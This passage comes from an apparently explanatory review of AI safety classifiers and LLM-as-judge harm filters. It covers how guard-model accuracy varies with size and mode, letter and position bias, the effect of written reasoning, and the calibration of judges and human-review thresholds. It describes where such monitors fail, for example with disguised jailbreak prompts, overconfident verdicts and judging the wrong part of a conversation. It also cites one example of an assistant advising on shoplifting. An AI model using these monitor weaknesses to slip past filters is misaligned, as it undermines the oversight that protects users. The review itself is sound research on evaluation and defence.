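For example, if the guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, the estimate is 0.75. A user can choose how high the estimate must be before the filter blocks a text.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family of safety classifiers, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained at 0.6B, 4B and 8B parameters on 1.19 million examples. These classifiers have a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

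| Guard family and test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ShieldGemma (2B, 9B, 27B)** | | | |
| Its own test prompts | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Its own test responses | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.758 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.805 |
| ToxicChat | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.729 |
| **Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B)** | | | |
| English prompts, seven sets | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| English responses, seven sets | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
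| Chinese prompts, three sets | 0.808 | 0.846 | 0.851 |
| Chinese responses, four sets | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.850 |
| Responses in 17 languages | 0.742 | 0.781 | 0.776 |

ShieldGemma's F1 score barely changes with model size. The 27B model scored half a point higher than the 2B model on the team's own test prompts and 1.5 points higher on its test responses. Each of these tests has about 2,250 examples, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. On OpenAI Moderation, a set of web texts that OpenAI labelled for harm, the 27B model's F1 was slightly lower than the 2B model's.

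Qwen3Guard gains a bit more from size, but mostly between 0.6B and 4B. Doubling the size to 8B raises F1 by less than a point on the English and Chinese tests and slightly lowers it on two of the response tests. The only large gain is on prompts in 40 languages, where the 8B guard scores ten points higher than the 0.6B guard. In strict mode, F1 on English prompts rises only from 0.902 to 0.921, while the average for the 30 languages with the least training coverage rises from 0.722 to 0.839. More parameters seem to help a guard apply a rule in languages with less training data.

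The scores for both families are somewhat inflated. *ShieldGemma* reports F1 at whichever blocking threshold gives the best result, and a user wouldn't know that threshold in advance. The Qwen averages take the better of the two modes on each test. Using the same mode on every test lowers the average on English prompts to about 0.85 for the 0.6B guard and 0.86 for the 8B guard. The 8B guard then no longer beats PolyGuard, a 7B model with only one mode, which averages 0.87. The effect of size is small either way.

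Whether a guard runs in strict or loose mode often affects its score far more than its size does. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8B Qwen guard scores 0.689 in strict mode and 0.828 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, it scores 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also reports that doubling the share of safe examples in training made a guard more permissive.

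Another developer's tests also show that the effect of model size depends on the mode. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the average score of the Qwen guards across languages rises from 82.6 at 0.6B to 87.1 at 8B in loose mode, but falls from 79.9 to 78.9 in strict mode. The developer's own guards improve from 83.6 at 0.6B to 88.4 at 8B.

Size seems to matter even less when guards come from different companies. On ToxicChat, the 0.6B Qwen guard in loose mode scores 0.777, ahead of the 27B ShieldGemma at 0.729. On OpenAI Moderation, the 2B ShieldGemma does about as well as the 8B Qwen guard. Meta's 12B Llama Guard 4 averages 0.759 on the English prompts, while the 8B Llama Guard 3 averages 0.794. Those two guards come from different generations, so the drop probably has little to do with their sizes.

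These curves are flat partly because small guards can be trained on labels from much larger models. The Qwen team labelled its unlabelled training data by a vote among several models, including ones with 72B and 235B parameters. The votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a set labelled by people. A 32B model later helped correct mistakes. Although the 0.6B guard takes little compute to run, producing it required heavy use of models more than a hundred times its size.

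Some of the tests are also too easy to separate the sizes. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, the three Qwen guards score between 0.990 and 0.995 in strict mode. On other tests, label errors and policy disagreements may hold scores down at every size. A larger guard can't gain much when most of the remaining "mistakes" are cases labelled under a different rule.

### A small classifier on a larger model's internal states

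*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) suggests that much smaller models may be enough. It reports a classifier of 12.6 million parameters that detects harmful prompts about as well as some 7B guard models, although the layer sizes it lists add up to about 13.9 million.

Khatri and colleagues classify prompts as harmful or harmless using the internal states of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. Llama processes the whole prompt, and a small six-layer network then classifies it using only the 4,096 numbers at the last word in the final layer. The researchers train only this network and keep Llama fixed.

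| Test | Classifier's F1 | Some guards in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct requests only | 0.991 | none |
| BeaverTails | 0.827 | WildGuard 7B 0.844, BeaverDam 7B 0.899 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.835 | WildGuard 7B 0.819, Llama Guard 3 8B 0.773 |

The classifier takes its input from a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which does most of the processing needed to turn a sentence into something a simple classifier can sort. These results therefore don't show that a model with 12.6 million parameters can judge harm on its own. Khatri and colleagues describe their classifier as competitive with guards over 1,000 times larger, but a 7B guard is about 560 times larger than the classifier alone and smaller than the classifier and the Llama model combined.

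The small network can still save a lot of money. If a company already uses the Llama model to answer users, it has to process every prompt anyway, and Khatri and colleagues found that the extra check took less than a millisecond. The saving largely disappears if the company checks prompts for a different model, because it would have to run Llama too. Outsiders also can't use the method on a commercial model if they can't see its internal states.

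Khatri and colleagues trained their classifier only on the internal states of an 8B model, so their result doesn't show that a small model is enough. Showing that would require training the same classifier on the internal states of, say, a 0.5B or 1B model. The 0.6B Qwen guard is much better evidence for small judges, because it classifies the text without help from a larger model. It scored about 0.86 on BeaverTails responses and 0.85 on Aegis 2.0 prompts in strict mode, though the tests may not have been identical.

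The comparison with other guards has further problems. Khatri and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the same datasets and copied the rivals' scores from other papers. Their classifier could therefore learn each dataset's labelling rule, while many of the rivals had learned a different one. Its score of 0.991 on WildJailbreak is also less impressive than it looks, because Khatri and colleagues left out the prompts that disguise a harmful request.

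Khatri and colleagues conclude that the Llama model already "knows" when a prompt is harmful. Its internal states must contain useful information, or the classifier would not work. But the classifier is a six-layer network with millions of parameters, so it could have learned complicated rules of its own from the roughly 80,000 WildJailbreak training prompts. Their further claim, that a straight line could separate harmful from harmless states, should be tested with a much simpler classifier.

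### New rules and new harms

A judge's high score on the rule it was trained on is poor evidence that it can follow a different rule. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports scores on 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics. The Qwen guards' training policy had a category for these topics, and even the 0.6B guard scored 0.843 in strict mode. The 27B ShieldGemma, which had no such category, scored 0.153.

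This 69-point gap has almost nothing to do with size, and probably not much to do with general ability either. About 61% of the prompts were harmful according to the Qwen team, so a judge that called every prompt harmful would score 0.76. ShieldGemma did far worse because it classified most of the harmful prompts as safe, as expected from its own policy.

It is harder to tell whether larger guards cope better with new rules. The ShieldGemma team thinks its larger guards generalise slightly better to new kinds of harm and styles of text, but says this needs more testing. Its evidence is that the 9B and 27B guards beat the 2B guard by between one and two points on average across two outside datasets. The measure this time is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a guard's performance at every blocking threshold.

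That small advantage varies by benchmark. The 9B guard gains two points on OpenAI Moderation and almost nothing on ToxicChat, while the 27B guard gains three points on ToxicChat and nothing on OpenAI Moderation. If size reliably helped with unfamiliar material, the 27B guard should have improved on both.

OpenAI Moderation is the more relevant test here because the ShieldGemma team replaced its own definitions of harm in the prompt with OpenAI's, so the guards had to apply wording they hadn't been trained on. The 2B guard performed as well as the 27B one. However, the definitions cover familiar subjects such as hate, harassment and sexual content, and a rule about financial scams, for example, would be a harder test.

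A trained guard may beat a much larger prompted model only on the rule it was trained to apply. On ShieldGemma's own prompts, the 2B guard scored 0.825, while GPT-4, given no worked examples, scored 0.810. GPT-4 came close even though it had no training on similar data, a disadvantage that *ShieldGemma* acknowledges.

Performance can be much lower when the policy is unfamiliar. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found F1 scores of only 0.21 to 0.60 for seven guards judging Chinese replies against a company's internal policy, though all the requests behind those scores had also been deliberately disguised. The seven guards don't form a size series, and models supplied most of the labels used to score them.

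One way around the problem is to train a guard to follow whatever policy the user supplies. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 20B and 120B versions, as a guard of this kind. Such a guard is more like a prompted judge, because it has to work out the rule from a written description each time. Size may well matter more for it than for a guard that always applies the same rule. Testing both versions on policies absent from their training would help settle this, especially if the policies covered new harms and not just new wording for old ones.

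## How multiple-choice questions and written reasoning change the score

A prompted judge has only its prompt to work from, so its score depends on how the researcher asks the question as well as on the model's size. Small changes to the question can raise or lower the score. In Bai and colleagues' main test, the model chose between two replies, which is easier than deciding whether a single reply is harmful.

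### From a prompt to a probability

Bai and colleagues produced each harm label in five steps:

1. They began the prompt with a few solved examples of the task, followed by the conversation to judge.
2. They added a principle for choosing, such as picking the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. They listed the two replies as options (A) and (B), and ended the prompt with "The answer is:".
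4. They read off the log-probabilities, a and b, that the model gave to the two labels as the next thing to write.
5. They converted these into two probabilities that add up to 1, using P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.5 for (A) and −1.5 for (B). The probabilities are then 0.607 and 0.223, and the remaining 0.170 covers everything else the model might have written. If we ignore that remainder, the probability of (A) is 0.607 / 0.830, or 0.73. Bai and colleagues used probabilities calculated this way as training labels, which led to much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1.

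The score depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so −3 and −4 would also give 0.73, even though the model would then write something other than a label 93% of the time. Scoring from probabilities therefore hides formatting failures, which eliminated most of the smallest models in Biskupski and Kleber's tests.

### Why choosing is easier than deciding

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain why showing a model the answer options helps. A model asked to name the first US president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With lettered options, it only has to compare a few concrete answers.

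Choosing between two replies also removes the need for a threshold. A yes-or-no verdict depends on whether the judge's estimate of a reply's harmfulness is above some cut-off, while a choice depends only on which reply the judge rates as less harmful. A lenient judge, such as Gemini in Keeman and Keeman's study, can therefore still choose correctly if it underestimates the harmfulness of both replies by about the same amount.

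Models are much worse at recognising that no option is right than at picking the right one. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a set of exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even their 52B model chose the new option too rarely. Bai and colleagues' template has no such option, so a judge can't report that both replies are dangerous.

Other formats require more of the judge. To pick one of nine kinds of harm, it has to distinguish each label from the others. In free-text grading, the model describes the problem in its own words, so its description can include that both replies are dangerous, but someone then has to turn the description into a score.

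### The same replies in two formats

*PersEvalBench* (2026) suggests how much a forced choice can raise a score, although it tests whether replies appropriately use what the assistant knows about a user, not whether they are harmful. Five judges compared the two replies in each of 403 pairs and picked the right one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the right one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs.

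Most of that gap comes from ties. The two replies got the same score in 35.9% of pairs, and the wrong reply scored higher in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise the 63% to 81%, reducing the advantage of comparing the replies directly from 26 points to about eight.

A finer score could also break many ties. In some experiments, Lee and colleagues had a model rate replies from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. Two replies whose most likely score is 4 might then get 3.9 and 4.2.

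*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) studied a task closer to judging harm and found no significant overall difference between scoring replies separately and comparing them directly. Many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores couldn't be used to compare replies. But Qwen2.5-72B did better when it scored replies separately. On one measure of coherence, its kappa with the reference labels was 0.353, against 0.245 when it compared replies directly.

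Comparing replies can also make a judge easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave replies irrelevant features that judges tend to favour. This flipped about 35% of choices between two replies but only 9% of absolute scores. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) also argues that comparisons amplify a judge's biases. A small irrelevant difference can decide a close comparison even when it is too small to move a reply's score from 3 to 4.

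### Letters and order

Judges may also favour a particular answer letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on knowledge and common-sense questions and measured how accuracy changed when they moved the correct answer to a different letter. A 30B Llama model got 68.2% right when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. An instruction-trained 40B Falcon model had the opposite bias, getting 38.3% right when the answer was always A and 69.1% when it was always D.

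A model that chooses option A too often may prefer the letter A or whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the two explanations by scrambling the letters, so that B might label the first option. This barely reduced GPT-3.5's bias, while removing the letters almost eliminated it, so the bias came mainly from the letters. Some other models also strongly preferred certain positions. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues don't recommend it as a fix. Telling GPT-3.5 to consider the options fairly did little to reduce its bias.

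With two replies, the usual correction is to ask twice, swapping the order, and average the results. If the reply that got 0.73 as option A gets 0.55 as option B, its average is 0.64.

Zheng and colleagues' model of the bias helps explain why averaging the two orders works. They treat each observed probability as a product of two parts, one for the letter and one for the content. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), these parts are added. Let c be the evidence from the content and b the bonus for being option A. Then c + b = 1.0 in the first order, where the reply is option A, and c − b = 0.2 in the second, where it is option B. This gives c = 0.6 and b = 0.4. The content alone would give the reply a probability of 0.65, almost the same as the simple average.

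The bonus changes the verdict only when it outweighs the content. If c were 0.3, the judge would choose option A in both orders, and so pick a different reply each time. The average over the two orders would be 0.57, which still favours the reply with the better content.

Repeating each question with the options swapped doubles the number of model runs, and questions with more options need more orderings. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues that needs less computation, estimates how much the model favours each option letter from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and corrects for it in the rest.

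Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, but Bai and colleagues don't describe doing so. This probably matters more for their test scores than for their training labels. A preference model scores each reply separately, without the letters, so if the order was random, letter bias would have added noise to the labels without training the preference model to favour any particular kind of reply.

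It isn't clear whether the bias shrinks with model size. Lee and colleagues found more bias in smaller PaLM 2 judges, while Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within model families. One possible explanation is that the extra weight a model gives an answer letter varies unpredictably, but larger models get more evidence from the content, so the extra weight changes fewer of their verdicts.

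The way researchers read a model's answer may also exaggerate the problem. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares letter probabilities with the answers that instruction-trained models write, and argues that these models are more robust than the probabilities suggest.

### Reasoning before the verdict

To get written reasoning, Bai and colleagues rewrote the prompt as a conversation and began the assistant's answer with "Let's think step-by-step". They read the probabilities of the two letters after the model had written its reasoning. Written reasoning lets the model first describe what each reply would help the user do, then use that text when choosing. Without it, the model has to detect and weigh a subtle harm in the single step that produces the letter.

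Written reasoning raised accuracy mainly for the larger models. Small models probably wrote worse reasoning, which can lead to a wrong verdict. But this may not be the whole explanation, because in a related task, Bai and colleagues found that having a model criticise a reply before rewriting it helped small models and made no noticeable difference to large ones.

Reasoning also makes the probabilities extreme, because it usually names the preferred option and the letter that follows then gets a probability close to 1. Averaging over several samples recovers some of the uncertainty. If five samples give reply A probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.03 and 0.98, the average is 0.79. Bai and colleagues instead limited the probabilities they used as training labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, because more extreme labels made the assistant's replies more extreme.

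Lee and colleagues found a smaller benefit from reasoning. With short instructions, reasoning raised agreement with human choices about harm from 69.4% to 70.6%. With detailed instructions, agreement was 70.1% with or without reasoning. They used between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gain with short instructions could be due to chance. Agreement was higher, at 72.1%, when the model was given two worked examples and didn't use reasoning. Averaging over several samples of reasoning, which had helped slightly at Anthropic, lowered agreement.

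More recent models learn during training to reason at length before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on and off. The table gives their accuracy on the safety pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each model saw every pair in both orders.

| Prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
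| Plain question | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Reasoning switched on | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| Seven worked examples | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Written rubric for safety | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% |

Written reasoning helped only the 4B model, and by much less than on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where it raised accuracy from 77% to 96%. It also made the 4B model more consistent when the order of the safety replies changed.

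The rubric was far more useful. It raised the 1.7B model to the level of the 4B model given a plain question, and added only about a quarter to the computation. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that a rubric helps more than open-ended reasoning because judging safety is mostly a matter of applying a policy. That seems right, but they wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from telling the judge how the benchmark defines a good reply.

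The rubric did not beat reasoning for the 0.6B model, although the paper claims it did at every size. With the rubric, that model scored below the 50% it would have got by always answering A. A judge apparently needs some minimum ability before it can use written rules.

Reasoning can make a judge a worse filter when it must flag very few safe texts. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how well models label single texts safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but an 8B Llama model fine-tuned for the task flagged 15.3% of safe texts when it reasoned. Chegini and colleagues therefore raised the blocking threshold until each judge flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. The fine-tuned model then caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. The larger QwQ model (32B) also caught fewer unsafe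 texts when it reasoned, 16.8% compared with 30.6% without reasoning.

The cause is the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022. In one example, a model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. If a judge gives its wrong verdicts a probability close to 100%, raising the threshold removes correct verdicts along with the wrong ones.

Chegini and colleagues found that telling the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped. On ToxicChat, this raised the share of unsafe texts that QwQ caught when it used reasoning, from 21.5% to 40.1%, although judges still generally did better without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues also found that averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well for detecting unsupported claims, but they don't report the same test for harm.

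### Sixteen ways to ask

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two replies and drew one at random for each pair, so each label reflects only one principle. The preference model averages over the principles because it learns from many similar pairs that the judge labelled under different ones. If 12 principles would give a reply 0.8 and the other four would give it 0.4, the preference model's best prediction is the mean, 0.7.

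They report that this made the preference model notably more robust than using a single principle did, but give no numbers. Kundu and colleagues used the method for the same reason, with four principles for each trait.

The principles differ in content as well as wording. One covers toxicity, racism and sexism, another covers what is suitable for families, and another is meant to prevent replies that are "too preachy". Averaging over them reduces the effect of any one phrasing but also mixes several definitions of harm.

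Picking a principle at random is less suitable for a filter, because the same reply could pass or fail depending on which principle is picked. Asking about all 16 principles would fix that, but it would take 16 times as many queries, or 32 times as many if each question is asked in both orders.

### Spotting harm without being asked

A high multiple-choice score is good evidence that a judge can rank two replies to the same message, which is enough for labelling training pairs. But a filter needs estimates of harm that are comparable across conversations. Suppose a judge scores the harmless reply 0.2 and the harmful one 0.4 in a conversation about cooking, and scores them 0.6 and 0.8 in one about explosives. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the harmful reply about cooking and block the harmless one about explosives, and no other threshold would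 classify all four replies correctly.

Asking a model about harm also prompts it to look for harm. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and their 52B assistant suggests taking small items such as candy and batteries. When asked to criticise this reply, the same model called the encouragement to steal "highly unethical". The assistant had been trained only to be helpful, so its first reply doesn't mean it couldn't recognise theft as wrong, but it didn't raise the problem until asked. A model's score on multiple-choice questions about harm is therefore weak evidence of how often it would object to something harmful while summarising a document or answering an ordinary request.

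## Whether a judge's confidence can be trusted

If a judge gives a probability with each verdict, a company can act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the confident verdicts are right more often than the doubtful ones. A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

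### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It gives 50 of them with 90% confidence, and 40 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The judge is overconfident by ten points in the first group and perfectly calibrated in the second. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error (ECE):

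(50/100) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

Real judges give many different probabilities, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins, often ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Confidence is the probability of the verdict the judge chose, so it is never below 50% on a yes-or-no question.

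An accurate judge can be badly calibrated. One that is right 95% of the time but always reports 60% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35. A judge that flips a coin and always reports 50% confidence is useless, yet its ECE is about zero.

A judge can be fairly accurate and well calibrated, yet its confidence may not help anyone find its mistakes. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. To pick out cases for review, a company needs a judge that tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong.

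Calibration also depends on what counts as the right answer. Suppose 70% of people would call a reply harmful, and the judge gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7. A majority of five randomly chosen people would call it harmful about 84% of the time, so the judge would look underconfident against majority votes.

### Early results on questions of fact

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured the calibration of base models with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included five worked examples. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on a task it did badly on.

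These results depended on the format. The models were well calibrated when they could see the options and answer with a letter. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated, and putting 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this.

Kadavath and colleagues also turned the tasks into true/false questions, a format closer to asking whether a single reply is harmful. They took the correct answer and one random wrong answer to each question and asked whether each was true. The 52B model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. That exception would matter for a filter that acts only on its most confident verdicts. (In related tests, they had models judge their own answers.)

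A model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues weren't surprised, since this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. They largely fixed the problem on three tests by adjusting the temperature, T, which means dividing the log-probabilities by T before converting them to probabilities. If the log-probabilities of two options differ by 4, the favoured one has a probability of 0.98. At T = 2.5, the value they used, this falls to 0.83. The favoured option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

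Most of these questions were about facts or reasoning, not harm. A judge of harm may be unsure of a fact, such as whether two chemicals react dangerously, or unsure whether the policy covers the case. Good calibration on factual questions is weak evidence of good calibration on questions about policy.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues expected this calibration to carry over to their harm labels. They plotted the calibration of their 52B feedback model on their comparison questions about helpfulness, honesty and harm, and called it reasonably good. They didn't report an ECE, and the plot can't be very precise. Even if the 438 questions were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would have about 44, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy would be 13 points.

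The preference model was trained on the feedback model's probabilities as soft labels. A hard label rounds the probability to 0 or 1, so 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1. If the feedback model is well calibrated, it picks the wrong reply in 45% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.55, and hard labels mark all those wrong picks as certain. The preference model can then keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the scores it gives the two replies. With a soft label of 0.55, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.2.

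Bai and colleagues suspected that soft labels worked better than hard ones because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. They compared the two by the quality of the trained assistants' replies and gave no figures.

Soft labels lost this advantage when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and the 40% to 60% they settled on helped more.

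Clamping doesn't restore calibration. When almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, almost every clamped label is exactly 0.4 or 0.6, so the labels no longer separate strong preferences from weak ones. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the labels are also underconfident by 20 points, because they give its preferred answer a probability of only 60%.

Clamping probably helped because it limits how far apart the preference model's scores need to be. The target gap is 0.4 for a label of 0.6, but 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With smaller gaps, the assistant gains less reward from extreme replies.

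### Current judges are overconfident about harm

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts from seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Each model chose whether to flag each text. Hu measured confidence from the probabilities of the letters that stood for the two choices, and also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE, letter probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
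|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

All six models were overconfident. OLMo was better calibrated than Gemma, even though OLMo missed more than half of the harmful texts and Gemma was right far more often.

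Gemma's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 is almost the same as its error rate of 17.3%. This happens when a judge is nearly 100% confident in every verdict, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then about equal to the share of verdicts it gets wrong. OLMo's figures imply an average confidence of about 80%.

A lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean that a larger judge is better at recognising its own uncertainty. The 32B Qwen model's ECE was 0.069 lower than the 7B model's, but its error rate was lower by the same amount, 6.9 points, and it seems to have been just as confident overall. This is only one pair of models, and Hu ran the larger one partly at reduced numerical precision.

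An overall expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide large differences between harmful and harmless texts. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged almost every text as harmful.

Guard models are also often poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 on prompts and 0.114 on responses, and several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Newer versions weren't consistently better calibrated. From the first Llama Guard to the third, average ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.161 on prompts but rose slightly on responses, from 0.227 to 0.240. In Hu's tests, guards were better calibrated on average than general-purpose models, with an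 ECE of 0.13 against 0.205 on datasets they weren't known to have trained on, but some guards still missed many harmful texts.

Guard models can base their confidence on the wrong part of a conversation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the assistant's reply with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's message was harmless and 16.4% when it was harmful. A blank reply is harmless in both cases, so the guard was partly judging the user's message.

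A judge can also be miscalibrated because it is underconfident. On prompts that used jailbreaks, the WildGuard model had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. That F1 means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points must therefore come from correct verdicts in which the model had too little confidence. Liu and colleagues emphasise overconfidence, but a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence, could make WildGuard's calibration worse on these prompts.

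Evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning improves calibration. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it inflated confidence and harmed calibration in content moderation, much as it did for Bai's feedback model. But Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further training in reasoning, and its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. Its accuracy was also much higher, at 81.5%. The extra training may have helped more than the reasoning itself, and Hu ran this model only once.

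### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Adjusting the temperature can remove much of the overconfidence. Hu chose a temperature for each model using half of the texts and tested it on the other half. The chosen temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Liu and colleagues had much less success when they chose each guard's temperature on one dataset and used it on the others. This reduced the first Llama Guard's average ECE on responses from 0.227 to 0.194, but raised that of another guard, MD-Judge, from 0.114 to 0.145. They also tried dividing each probability by the one the guard gave to a blank input, which requires no labelled data. This helped most guards on prompts, but raised WildGuard's ECE on prompts from 0.144 to 0.241.

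The two studies tested different kinds of models, but the choice of data probably explains much of the difference in results. A temperature that works on one set of texts may not suit another, so a company should choose it using labelled examples of its own traffic.

Those examples should also contain a realistic share of harmful texts. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and flags a text with 90% confidence. The odds that the text is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 5% of real traffic is harmful and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 9 to 19, which is a 32% chance that the flag is right. Most safety tests are far more evenly balanced than real traffic, so their calibration figures could be very misleading for a filter.

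Asking a model to state its confidence is sometimes the only option, because some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. Stated confidence was better calibrated than letter probabilities for all six models Hu tested, but letter probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found no calibration advantage for stated confidence over probabilities when older models chose the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error was 0.215 with stated confidence and 0.217 with probabilities, while Mistral-7B's was 0.414 and 0.374.

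Jung and colleagues calibrated the judge's confidence much better by having it imitate a panel of people. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples of one person's choices, and averaged the probabilities. The expected calibration error fell to 0.095 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.075 for Mistral-7B. Disagreement between the simulated people lowers the judge's confidence, which seems useful for judging harm as well, but they tested only general preferences and summaries.

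### Sending uncertain cases to people

Calibrated probabilities make it easy to decide which verdicts people should check. Review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of review. If review costs $0.50 and an undetected mistake costs $5, people should check every verdict with less than 90% confidence.

Overconfidence makes this rule expensive. The judge in the first example gave 50 verdicts at 90% confidence but got only 80% of them right. The company would accept all 50, expecting five mistakes that cost $25 in total. It would actually get ten mistakes, costing $50, when reviewing all 50 verdicts would have cost $25. If the judge is underconfident, people end up reviewing cases that it could have handled.

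Bachar and colleagues developed a system of this kind for moderation. They trained a small model to predict whether a judge's verdict is correct from its probabilities, its stated confidence and other signals, and report that this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing methods. They estimated that reviewing a case costs 64% as much as missing a mistake, so review should be worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 64%. But their formula adds a cost for each missed mistake and also subtracts one for each mistake caught, which double-counts the benefit of catching a mistake. With calibrated scores, the system would therefore send cases to people whenever the chance of a mistake was above 32%.

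A company can also set the threshold directly from human labels, without relying on the judge's probabilities being calibrated. Jung and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Collect human labels for a small sample, such as 500 items.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count how often the verdicts above it disagree with people.
3. Calculate a 90% upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
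4. Lower the threshold step by step, stopping before the upper limit exceeds the error rate the company will accept.

For a target of 10% errors, a threshold with five errors in 100 verdicts would pass, but one with six would fail.

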